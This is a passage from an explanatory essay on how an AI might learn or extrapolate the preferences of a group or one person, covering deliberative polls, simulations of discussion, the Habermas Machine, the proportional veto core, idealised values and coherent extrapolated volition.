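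Meta-agreement is also hard to reach. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) summarises objections by the philosophers Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello. The dimension has to mean something to the participants, or they couldn't discuss it. It has to set two considerations against each other, because people who cared about only one would agree on the answer. Participants don't have to agree on the answer, but they all have to understand the dimension in the same way and put every option in the same place on it.

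One of Ottonelli and Porello's objections concerns people who give weight to both considerations. Suppose everyone gives coal 10 points for cheapness and 0 for cleanliness, gas 4 for each, and wind 0 for cheapness and 9 for cleanliness. Someone who cares about only one consideration puts gas in the middle. Someone who adds up the points gets 10 for coal, 9 for wind and 8 for gas, and ranks gas last. That ranking doesn't fit the line, even though this person agrees with everyone else about what the issue is and where each option stands. People who are open to both sides can therefore bring the cycle back.

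However, Dryzek and List's argument doesn't need everyone's preferences to fit the line, because a rough fit can be enough to prevent cycles, as in the Dutch election of 2017. Whether discussion makes enough people's preferences fit is an empirical question.

### Thirteen issues before and after discussion

List and his co-authors looked for an answer in *deliberative polls*. Organisers interview a random sample of the public about an issue, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. The participants discuss the issue in randomly assigned small groups, where moderators try not to steer them towards or away from consensus. Participants also question panels of competing experts. At the end, they answer the original interview questions again.

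The researchers used nine of these polls, which covered 13 issues and had between 132 and 343 participants each. For each issue they found the line along which the most participants had single-peaked rankings, and recorded the share who did. A share of 1 rules out cycles. If nobody ranks options as tied, the share can't fall below 2/3 with three options, 1/3 with four or 2/15 with five. The three ministers in their original cycle are at the minimum of 2/3, because at most two of them have single-peaked rankings along any one line.

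Across the 13 issues, the share rose by 0.101 on average, but the rise depended heavily on how much public attention each issue had already received.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (six Texas polls on electricity policy, one in New Haven on sharing tax revenue between towns) | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
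| High (an Australian republic, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on revenue sharing, where the options run naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing. The pattern holds after a rough correction for the number of options. List and colleagues also measured how concentrated the participants' first choices were. Concentration fell for nine of the 13 issues, so the pattern isn't a side effect of people agreeing more about the answer.

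Learning seems to matter. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, the share rose by 0.147 among participants who finished the weekend knowing more and by 0.052 among the rest. On the three high-attention issues, it rose by 0.081 in the better-informed group and fell by 0.106 in the other. People weren't assigned to learn more or less, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of this. But an experiment in the New Haven poll supports the view that discussion caused the rise. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, and in both halves the rise on revenue sharing came largely or entirely around the time they discussed it.

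This is good evidence that discussion can give preferences more structure. It is weaker evidence that discussion eliminates majority cycles, because all 13 issues already had a majority winner before the participants met. Discussion had a more visible effect on which option won, changing the winner on eight of the 13 issues. An AI that had learned the group's majority preferences before the discussion would have been wrong about the winner on those eight issues afterward.

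Before the weekend of the Australian poll, 170 participants put a directly elected president first and 69 preferred one appointed by parliament. Afterwards the figures were 67 and 209. The line that fitted best also changed. At first, direct election was in the middle, between appointment by parliament and keeping the Queen, and it was the majority winner. By the end, appointment by parliament was in the middle, and it won. The ministers' table has the same pattern, but the poll can't show whether the new line changed people's preferences or the other way round.

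The result on high-attention issues is probably the relevant one for a cabinet. Ministers who have fought over the budget for years are more like Australians debating the monarchy than Texans hearing about electricity planning for the first time.

### When discussion creates a cycle

Computer simulations are less encouraging. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated groups whose members announce their rankings in turn, while the others adjust theirs towards what they hear. In their simulations, discussion tended to produce incoherent group preferences when members were strongly biased towards their own opinions, whether or not they reached meta-agreement.

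In the version without ties that Sahrani describes, a listener who gives weight *b* to their own opinion moves to the ranking *r*′ that minimises

*b* × *d*(own ranking, *r*′)² + (1 − *b*) × *d*(speaker's ranking, *r*′)².

One measure of the distance *d* amounts to counting the pairs of options that two rankings place in opposite orders. Sahrani repeated the simulations with 51 members and three options, and found no cycles after the discussions when *b* was below 0.73.

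In the three ministers' original cycle, every two rankings differ on two pairs of options. Suppose *b* is 0.6 and minister 1 speaks first. For each listener, the penalty is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for staying put, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for moving one step towards minister 1, and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for adopting minister 1's ranking. Both listeners therefore move one step. Minister 2 now ranks defence, health, tax cuts, and minister 3 ranks health, tax cuts, defence. The cycle has gone, and the majority ranking is health, defence, tax cuts, the same as minister 1's. Further discussion doesn't change the majority ranking. If minister 2 or minister 3 had spoken first, that minister's ranking would have become the majority ranking.

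Now raise *b* to 0.8. Staying put costs 0.8 and moving one step costs 1, so nobody moves and the cycle remains.

Discussion can even start a cycle at this level of bias. Suppose minister 3 begins with health, tax cuts, defence, so that two of the three ministers put health first. Minister 2 speaks first and announces defence, tax cuts, health, the reverse of minister 3's ranking. Minister 3's penalty is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for staying put and 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 for moving one step, so he moves. He swaps either his top two or his bottom two, at random. If he swaps his top two, he ends up with tax cuts, health, defence, which puts the committee in the original cycle, and none of the three will move again. Members who are stubborn but not immovable compromise only on their sharpest disagreements, and the rankings they end up with can form a cycle.

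In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy used a similar model to measure the advantage of speaking first. They simulated groups of 3 to 99 members with random starting views and unequal influence on one another. In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close as anyone's to the final majority ranking in about 54 per cent of runs, compared with about 25 per cent for members who neither spoke first nor had the most influence. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were about 36 and 8 per cent. Having the most influence was a bigger advantage than speaking first in groups of three, but a smaller one once groups reached seven members.

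They also found that this advantage often accompanies increases in a looser version of single-peakedness that allows ties. So in these simulations, the first speaker tends to have the most influence in the discussions that most increase a group's coherence.

Simulated members are poor stand-ins for ministers. They never give reasons, and they move towards a colleague's ranking simply because they have heard it. Sahrani makes the same criticism, and built another model in which members also exchange beliefs about where each candidate stands on each policy. This model can also reduce cycles. Sahrani compared it with opinions recorded in *America in One Room*, a large deliberation experiment. The version in which members trusted by others held more firmly to their own opinions predicted participants' final views better than the version in which members trusted whoever knew most. Sahrani fitted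 and tested the model on the same data, so this is only weak evidence against the hope that discussion lets the best-informed minister prevail.

### The same question in different rooms

If discussion uncovers what a group really wants, similar groups that discuss the same question should reach similar conclusions. The Texas polls allow a rough comparison, because three electricity companies, Entergy, HL&P and SPS, asked separate groups to rank the same four policies. After discussion, energy conservation was the majority winner in the Entergy and SPS groups, while renewable generation won in the HL&P group. The best-fitting line also differed in each group. In the SPS group it put conservation between renewables and fossil fuels, while in the HL&P group it put renewables between fossil fuels and conservation. The groups came from different regions and didn't all start from the same views,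 so the discussions may not have caused these differences. Still, the results give no sign that every group would come to see the issue in the same way if it talked for long enough.

Discussion can also push groups apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike, so each group had a clearer collective view afterwards.

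Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish these two effects in *Deliberative Distortions?*. A discussion *homogenises* attitudes if it reduces their spread, and *polarises* them if it moves a group's average towards the nearer extreme. Their standard is what participants would think with unlimited information and reflection. A group's attitudes can become more alike, and so easier for an AI to learn, without getting any closer to that standard.

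The design of the deliberation probably makes a large difference. In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, Fishkin (2025) argues from real examples that deliberation can reduce polarisation. He is the best-known advocate of deliberative polls and so not a neutral judge, but his claim is compatible with the Colorado result. Deliberative polls mix people at random and give them balanced materials, while the Colorado groups consisted mostly of like-minded neighbours. A cabinet drawn from a single party is more like the Colorado groups than a deliberative poll.

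### Drafting common ground by machine

Language models can now automate part of the process. The best-known system is the *Habermas Machine*, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, and the members rank them. The members then criticise the winning draft, the system writes revised versions, and the members choose again.

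Most of the selection happens before the members see any drafts. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the system writes 16 drafts at a time and predicts how each member would rank them. It keeps the winner under the Schulze rule, a voting method that picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. It repeats this until it has four drafts, then applies the same rule to the members' own rankings of those four.

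Tessler and his colleagues tested the system with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together during the exercise. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, and groups converged there too. On average, minority opinions had some influence on the winning statements.

Chooi and colleagues object that an average is not a guarantee, and that the Schulze rule can let a bare majority override a minority. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and the members regard the neutral ones as interchangeable. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze rule selects it.

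They propose a different test of common ground, the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every coalition a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30 per cent of the members can block a statement if all of them prefer more than 70 per cent of the possible statements to it. In general, a coalition *T* among *n* members blocks a statement if there is a set *S* of statements that everyone in *T* prefers, and

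share(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε.

The share of *S* is how often the language model would write a statement from that set. A larger allowance ε makes blocking harder, and the smallest ε at which nobody can block a statement measures how far that statement falls short of common ground.

In the committee of five from the discussion of reward models, three members rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. If a model writes each option a third of the time and ε is zero, the two-member minority can block A, the majority's favourite. The minority is 40 per cent of the committee and prefers B and C to A. B and C make up 67 per cent of the statements, which is more than the 60 per cent the minority needs. Everyone can block C, because everyone prefers B, so only B survives. The test therefore protects minorities, but it doesn't break the tie in the three ministers' cycle, where nobody can block anything and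 all three items count as common ground.

Its result also depends on what the language model tends to write. If the model produces A half the time and B and C a quarter each, the minority can no longer block A, because its two preferred options make up only 50 per cent of the statements. The majority can now block B, because A's share of 50 per cent exceeds the 40 per cent that three members out of five need. The common ground moves from B to A even though no member has changed their mind. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model matters, and say that it must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They see the dependence as useful because it stops a rare and offensive draft from counting as much as a common one. For a value learner it is also a drawback, because a developer can change the committee's common ground by retraining the model.

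No real group can read an infinite list of statements, so Chooi and colleagues worked out how many an AI has to sample. Their method has a high probability of finding a statement within the allowance ε, and the number of samples and questions to voters it needs grows roughly as 1/ε². They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. They also tested several methods on preferences that ChatGPT had generated for imaginary people. The Schulze rule sometimes chose statements that fell well short of common ground. Language models that wrote a common-ground statement directly did well, but much less so without being adapted to the population. The experiment doesn't show that real people would find the statements more acceptable.

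Participants may also adapt their proposals to the AI. *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (Behrens, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that showing people a summary of the group's views can reward those who submit proposals more extreme than the ones they want. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, supported by constructed examples. For instance, a minister who expects the AI to look for a middle position has a reason to exaggerate her own.

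These tools still need somebody to choose a rule for combining people's judgments. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose aligning powerful AI with the "will of humanity", which they define as the set of every person's considered judgments about possible futures. They hope that technology for large-scale discussion can detect this will, but they accept that an aggregation function has to turn the judgments into a decision, and they take no position on which function is right.

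### Finding the group's conclusion or choosing one

The Habermas Machine already predicts how members would rank drafts they never see. An AI could go further and simulate the ministers' whole discussion from their speeches and past votes, then report what they would conclude. That would spare the ministers a meeting and give the AI answers to questions the committee hasn't considered.

But "what the ministers would conclude" doesn't specify who speaks first, which dimension they settle on, how long they talk or what they have read. If these details are already fixed, for example because the committee meets on Tuesday and minister 1 always opens, the question may have a definite answer, and the simulation is a forecast that can be checked against the real meeting. If no meeting will take place, the AI has to choose the details itself, and in the simple model with *b* at 0.6 that choice determines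 the winner.

As with the order of decisions, the AI can check how much these details matter by repeating the simulation with different speakers, framings and evidence. If the ministers settle on defence in nearly every run, the AI has some reason to think that they lean towards defence and that a single discussion would reveal this. If each item wins a third of the runs, the AI has learned that discussion could lead the committee to choose any of them. Reporting the result of one run as the committee's considered view would then be misleading, even if the simulated debate sounds thoughtful.

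Agreement between the runs isn't conclusive either. The same language model plays all the ministers every time, and it may have biases of its own, such as towards compromise or the better-written argument. A thousand simulated discussions could then agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the ministers. Checking for this means comparing the simulations with real meetings of the same committee, on questions that the AI hasn't yet seen it decide, so evidence from imaginary voters isn't enough.

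A simulated decision wouldn't be binding even if it were accurate, just as a predicted vote wouldn't be. When ministers deliberate, they hear the objections, can answer them, and know what they have agreed to. A minister who reads that a simulation of him gave way to minister 2 hasn't given way himself, and he may reasonably want to hear the argument before he does.

### Whether people would defer to the result

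People who disagree about values may still accept a procedure for settling them. In a series of American surveys, respondents often disagreed about moral questions but said they were willing to let a process such as democracy resolve them. In one of the surveys, designed before ChatGPT came out, researchers asked 1,000 people how three imaginary AI systems should get their instructions. One of these systems was a very capable adviser that helps a government set policy and write laws.

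Letting the company that built the AI decide was unpopular for all three systems. Following the values of whoever uses the AI was popular for a personal assistant but much less so for the government adviser, presumably because a policy affects people who never use the system. Respondents generally preferred instructions that involved reflection, and their favourite was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believes would be best for society.

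That is some evidence that the public would accept an appeal to reflection in principle. But the survey described an AI that is wiser than any human and follows the intent of its instructions, and respondents had to judge a procedure without knowing what it would decide. People can easily favour "the best societal outcome" if they assume it will be the one they already support. In a harder test, researchers would show respondents a conclusion they dislike, tell them that a different order of speakers would have led to another, and ask whether they still accept the first one.

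## Is one person's extrapolated preference better defined than a group's?

Three ministers who deliberate may reach different conclusions depending on who speaks first. An AI that serves only one minister seems to avoid this difficulty when it only has to correct a factual mistake. If she picks a hospital site without knowing that it floods, the AI can work out, without a vote, that she would want a different site. Some extrapolations of her preferences are harder than this.

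### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers studied individuals' extrapolated preferences long before anyone thought of building them into an AI. According to *ideal-adviser theories*, what is good for a person depends on what an improved version of that person would advise. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full information and made no errors in reasoning. A fully informed minister would not need a briefing on flood risk, but she would want her actual self to read it.

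Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines a broader family of views, on which something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of idealisation. The process might give her all the relevant facts, remove her biases or make her attitudes consistent. These views are attractive because they allow people to be wrong about what they value. In Carlsmith's examples, one person dotes on a puppy that is really a robot with no feelings, and another campaigns passionately for a cause she would drop if she knew she was trying to impress a friend.

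The puppy's owner already has a clear aim, to make a conscious animal happy, and is factually mistaken about how to achieve it. The campaigner's case is harder because she wants both to support the cause and to have her friend's approval, and idealising her preferences requires deciding how much each desire counts. Carlsmith suspects that people find idealising views appealing partly because they think of cases like the puppy.

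### Extrapolating everyone

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should extrapolate the wishes of all humanity and act on the result. He starts with one man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. For larger questions, the AI would ask what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

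He uses these measures of how far the AI should trust an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far the result contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

When people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people share it, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable, it should leave the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down or call a programmer rather than guess.

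Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article that Yudkowsky and others edited, gives a deliberately extreme example. Nearly everyone would want to avoid destruction by an AI that turns the world into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the destruction and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If the designers' method found no agreement even about avoiding the destruction, the article recommends that they suspect the method.

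Under this approach, the AI would warn the three ministers against any plan that all of them would regret, and otherwise leave them to choose between health, defence and tax cuts. That restraint is sensible, but they asked for a ranking. Leaving the options open may be impossible too. If the committee must spend the money by April or lose it, an AI that waits for agreement has in effect chosen to spend nothing. Yudkowsky also gives no formula for coherence. He calls his measures ad hoc, and his 60-to-10 example relies on comparing the strength of different people's wishes.

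### One person, several idealised selves

Yudkowsky concedes that extrapolating even one person's preferences may not give a single result. In his example, Fred comes from a society that has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could design one. Yudkowsky thinks that different possible versions of the educated Fred would probably design different AIs.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect this kind of divergence. Someone who reads every book may end up with different values depending on which she read first. It can also be unclear whether an experience teaches a person something or corrupts her. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists who are glad they read it. Whether an altruist's idealised self is still an altruist depends on whether reading the novel counts as part of becoming fully informed or as brainwashing,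 and the facts about her don't settle which it is.

Full information may also make a person too different from who she is now. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who urges him to fill the world with tiny mirrors that perform some computation he can't understand, instead of with happy puppies. In a related objection, the philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed adviser can't fully know what a sheltered life is like, because part of knowing it is living it without knowing the alternatives.

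Asking the person which procedure she trusts may not settle the matter, because she may be torn about that too, or her answer may change with trivial circumstances. Asking her idealised self is circular, because the AI must already have idealised her to get an answer. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on them using the best procedure. It is also not enough to require that she approve of the procedure after going through it, since someone it had brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might approve too.

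Carlsmith considers two replies. Different procedures might converge on the same values, though he has no proof that they would. If they don't, their results may still have a lot in common. Almost no plausible version of Carlsmith wants to devote his life to eating bricks, so an AI that served him could confidently rule that out. It would then have a partial ordering of his options, much like the one a group has when nearly all its members agree.

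### A committee in one head

A person's values can also conflict before any extrapolation. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that proposals for aligning AI with a human usually neglect such conflicts.

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May published an experiment that tested whether people who weigh several criteria form circular preferences. He asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

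| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Partner X is better than Y on two of the three criteria, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students (27 per cent) preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the same cycle that a majority vote among the criteria would produce. The other 45 had consistent rankings. May chose the partners to make a cycle likely, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people's ordinary preferences are circular.

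The students' preferences as a group also formed a cycle. X beat Y by 39 to 23, Y beat Z by 57 to 5, and Z beat X by 33 to 29. But this cycle depended on the 17 students with circular preferences. Among the other 45, Y beat X by 23 to 22 and both beat Z comfortably, so the group ranking was Y, then X, then Z. In the ministers' case, by contrast, the committee's preferences are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent.

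In 1986, the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single person by treating the person's points of view as voters. If someone ranks three or more options from two or more points of view, no rule for combining those rankings meets the counterparts of all Arrow's conditions. A dictator in this setting is a criterion that always prevails, such as cost for someone who always prefers the cheaper option.

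One person's moral principles can conflict as well. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. The simplest of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be told as a series of changes to a population of very happy people:

1. Make them all slightly happier, and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. Since everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living, the result is no worse than the original.
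2. Replace this unequal population with an equally large one in which everyone has the same welfare, a little above that of the people added. If enough people were at the bottom, the equal population is at least as good.
3. Make everyone in the equal population slightly better off, though their lives are still barely worth living. This is an improvement.

The final population must therefore be better than the original. But many people also believe that some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the series starts with that happy population, the principles contradict one another. One thoughtful person can hold all of them, so the contradiction can arise without any disagreement between people.

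Eckersley argues that such theorems still apply to an AI that learns values from human feedback. If it turns what it learns into a complete ranking, it has to violate one of the principles, because the people who give the feedback are torn between them. He would rather the AI left some comparisons open, and he proves that it must leave at least two open in any cycle of this kind. In the ministers' cycle, if the AI leaves open only the comparison between health and tax cuts, it still ranks health above defence and defence above tax cuts. Together these imply that health ranks above tax cuts, so no comparison is left open.

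He is more hopeful about Arrow's theorem, which he thinks results from the difficulty of comparing people's preferences and the need to give people a reason to report them honestly. An AI may not face either problem. He is wrong about honesty, because Arrow's theorem would still hold if the AI could read everyone's rankings perfectly. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is the one that concerns misreporting.

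### Constructing one person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong published a research programme in 2019 for combining one person's conflicting preferences into a utility function. He and Sören Mindermann had already argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, even if the AI favours simple explanations. Someone who loses at chess might want to win but play badly, or want to lose and play well, so the AI has to make assumptions about the kinds of mistakes people make.

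Armstrong's programme starts with *partial preferences*, the limited comparisons that people make in their heads, such as that a delayed operation is worse than a delayed train, other things being equal. The AI adds answers to simple hypothetical questions, which stay close to the person's existing views. It then weighs and combines all these preferences, guided where possible by the person's *meta-preferences*, her preferences about her own preferences. Armstrong wanted an adequate result that keeps most of what the person cares about, and didn't claim it would be the only correct one.

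One of Carlsmith's objections to idealisation applies to this programme: he asks why a wish about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves, when both are only things a person wants. Suppose a minister likes steering money to her home town and wishes she didn't. Her wish might express her conscience or repeat what her colleagues expect her to say. The programme also needs default weights for conflicts that her meta-preferences don't cover, and whoever sets the defaults is choosing an aggregation rule for her. The choice matters little if every adequate set of weights gives the same advice, but if they give different advice about the hospital, the AI can't find her real preference by calculating more carefully.

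### What a person can settle for herself

Although an individual so far seems much like a committee, one person can compare her own concerns, approve or reject an account of her values, and correct her inconsistencies. The question is how far a committee can do the same.

It is easier to compare one person's concerns than different people's preferences. If a minister says that saving a million in costs isn't worth a year's delay to a clinic, the AI learns how the options rank on cost and urgency and also how much each matters to her, which is a kind of information that Arrow's theorem excludes. Some of her concerns, such as keeping a promise and saving a life, may still not be comparable. A good chair can also judge roughly how much each minister cares. The greater difference is in authority. A minister can give popularity little weight in her own thinking without wronging anyone, but minister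 3 has a complaint if the chair gives minister 3's preferences little weight.

A person can also reject what the AI tells her about herself. Yudkowsky holds that when one human helps another, say a friend helping Fred, the friend shouldn't claim to be following Fred's volition if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He thinks a superintelligent AI needs different precautions, because Fred might insist on a wish that would kill people. Carlsmith thinks a person could look at her idealised self and refuse to follow it, even if every procedure converged on that same self. On his view, she partly creates her values by making such choices.

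If Carlsmith is right, a person's approval makes the target definite but doesn't show that it was definite before. What the AI shows her first may also affect what she approves. One commenter on his essay suggests idealising people in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. But the commenter warns that early steps can change the balance between the person's conflicting desires, just as early decisions can shift power within a group.

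A committee can approve an account of its values by passing a resolution, if its rules allow this. An outvoted member hasn't personally accepted the account, though they may accept that the vote binds them. Humanity as a whole has no recognised procedure for giving or refusing approval.

The difference between a person and a group is clearest when their preferences are inconsistent. Arbital suggests several ways to help someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Most of them work less well for three ministers whose majority preferences form the same cycle.

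| Way to help | One person with circular tastes | Three ministers in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Offer all three options at once | She picks one | Each minister picks a different one |
| Measure how much each option would please | The AI compares her own reactions | The AI has to compare different people's reactions |
| Explain the cycle and ask again | She may see a reason to change her mind | No minister has an inconsistency to correct |
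| Prevent harm and leave the choice alone | She chooses for herself | They still need a procedure for choosing |

A person's authority over her own values is stronger at a single time than across her life. Suppose a 30-year-old tells an AI to ignore any religious conversion she may undergo later. At 60 she converts and objects to that instruction. The AI now has to choose between the instructions of what are effectively two people, and it can't consult the younger one.

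For most decisions, though, an individual has an accepted way to settle what she wants, even when extrapolation gives several answers. A committee with clear standing orders has a similar way to settle its official decisions, but standing orders don't settle what each member ought to value.

### Extrapolating before or after combining

An AI that extrapolates a group's preferences must also choose whether to extrapolate each member's preferences and then combine the results, or to combine the members' present views and extrapolate from there.

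If drawing a conclusion from premises counts as a very small extrapolation, the three judges from the doctrinal paradox show that the order of extrapolating and combining can matter. Extrapolating each judge's views first gives the conclusion-based verdict, not liable, while combining their views on the premises first gives the premise-based verdict, liable. The verdicts differ even though the extrapolation is a single step of logic that every judge accepts. A real extrapolation would go much further and might change the judges' minds about the premises. The order wouldn't matter if the judges could stand in a line of the kind List describes, because both methods would then give the middle judge's verdict.

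Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't fit neatly into either order. He wants the AI to extrapolate how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together", then look for agreement. Each person's extrapolated wishes would therefore already reflect everyone else's influence. If an early speaker can pull a simulated committee towards her ranking, something similar could happen during the extrapolation, and the people concerned would never see it.

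### Discovering a group's wants or choosing them

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that extrapolating a person and extrapolating humanity are entirely different tasks. In his example, an AI's designers pick an extrapolation procedure that changes nothing. Applied to one person, it returns the original person, who already wants things and can object to a bad account of her wishes. It gives no result for billions of people, because they disagree, including about how to resolve disagreements. Someone first has to choose a *mapping*, a procedure that turns many people into one set of wants. Humanity can't object that the mapping misrepresents it, because there is no collective will until someone chooses a mapping.

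Reasonable-looking mappings can produce horrifying results. If the AI always follows a majority, a group of 51 per cent who agree about everything and would mildly enjoy hurting the rest will get their way. Another mapping rescales people's utilities to have the same variance, then adds them up. Cederborg imagines Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to one outcome and the lowest to every other. With *n* outcomes, rescaling puts Bob's favourite about √*n* above the others. Someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half equally has a gap of only 2. With a million outcomes, Bob therefore outweighs about 500 such people, and there are vastly more than a million possible futures. He would have no such advantage in a vote on only three options, which may be why the method looks harmless.

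A third mapping, a version of coherent extrapolated volition, gives everyone a delegate. The delegates negotiate, knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them chosen at random will decide alone. Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If the talks fail, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up everything they hoped for to avoid the random choice. Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection in a 2023 note added to the Arbital article, and agreed that the negotiations should not start from a random dictator.

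Cederborg thinks that if the designers tried to protect people by allowing only changes that leave nobody worse off, no action by a powerful AI would qualify among billions of people. A commenter countered with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic can share twenty new cakes. The fanatic dislikes each cake a heretic gets as much as he likes one of his own. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he still gains two cakes' worth, and everyone is better off. Cederborg replied with a man who, however many cakes he received, would rather have no AI than one that failed to punish heretics. The commenter thought this view might not survive extrapolation, but Cederborg needs only one person in the world to keep it. His case is much weaker for three ministers, who can probably find some changes that suit them all, though perhaps not enough to settle a budget.

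Another commenter concluded that whoever resolves other people's disagreements has to rely on their own values, so the AI ends up serving a society of copies of its designer. Arbital anticipates this complaint, granting that somebody chooses how to combine people's wishes but pointing out that making oneself emperor is also a choice, and a more selfish one than acting on what everyone would agree to. People who expect to disagree about the answer may also agree on a method beforehand, like scientists who disagree about an electron's mass but accept the same experiments. The analogy is imperfect because the electron has a mass whichever method they use. Still, a chosen mapping need not be arbitrary, and people can have good reasons to reject Bob's.

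Seth Herd, who also commented, thought researchers should first study AI systems that follow instructions, since developers are more likely to build those. Cederborg answered that people might later use such a system to build one that serves humanity as a whole. They couldn't ask it for the right mapping, because that question has no correct answer until someone chooses one, however clever the AI is.

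Cederborg also argues that any AI that does what a group wants must deny individuals control over what the AI wants for them. In his example, Dave enjoys cracking his knuckles, and everyone else would prefer him to become someone who doesn't. They all care equally, and nobody has any views about personal freedom. An AI that follows the group would change Dave, though it would leave him alone if it gave him a real say about himself. The example shows that a group's wants don't guarantee individuals this control, but a group can want to give it, as cabinets do when they give ministers their own remits. Cederborg could fairly answer that Dave would then be safe only as long as the group kept wanting this.

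His claim that a group's wants must be chosen is convincing for humanity, but less so for a committee that already has rules. Under their existing standing orders, the three ministers can already pass a resolution, as a body, rejecting the AI's account of the committee's priorities. But they adopted those orders to make decisions, not to work out what they would decide after years of reflection. If they want the AI to act on what they would decide after such reflection, they will have to authorise a way of working that out.

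### Values as more than preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, attributes some of these difficulties to recording values as preferences. A ranking doesn't show whether a minister puts health first out of lasting conviction or because of recent bad press. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would record enough structure for an AI to distinguish lasting values from passing preferences, take account of people's social circumstances, and apply their values to new situations.

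This could help with the budget. Suppose minister 1 wants health spending because cold, damp homes are making people ill, and minister 3 wants tax cuts because the same households can't pay their heating bills. An AI that knew only their rankings would see a conflict, but one that knew their reasons could suggest insulating the homes, which both might prefer to their original first choices. Similarly, knowing why one of May's students liked each partner could help the AI talk through a circular preference with that student.

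But ministers can understand one another's reasons perfectly and still disagree about how much each reason matters. Collecting reasons also gives the AI more propositions to combine, so the doctrinal paradox can arise again. And telling a lasting value from a passing preference raises Carlsmith's question about the novel again. A minister who starts to care about hospitals when her father falls ill may just be upset for a few weeks, or she may have noticed something she will wish she had always cared about.
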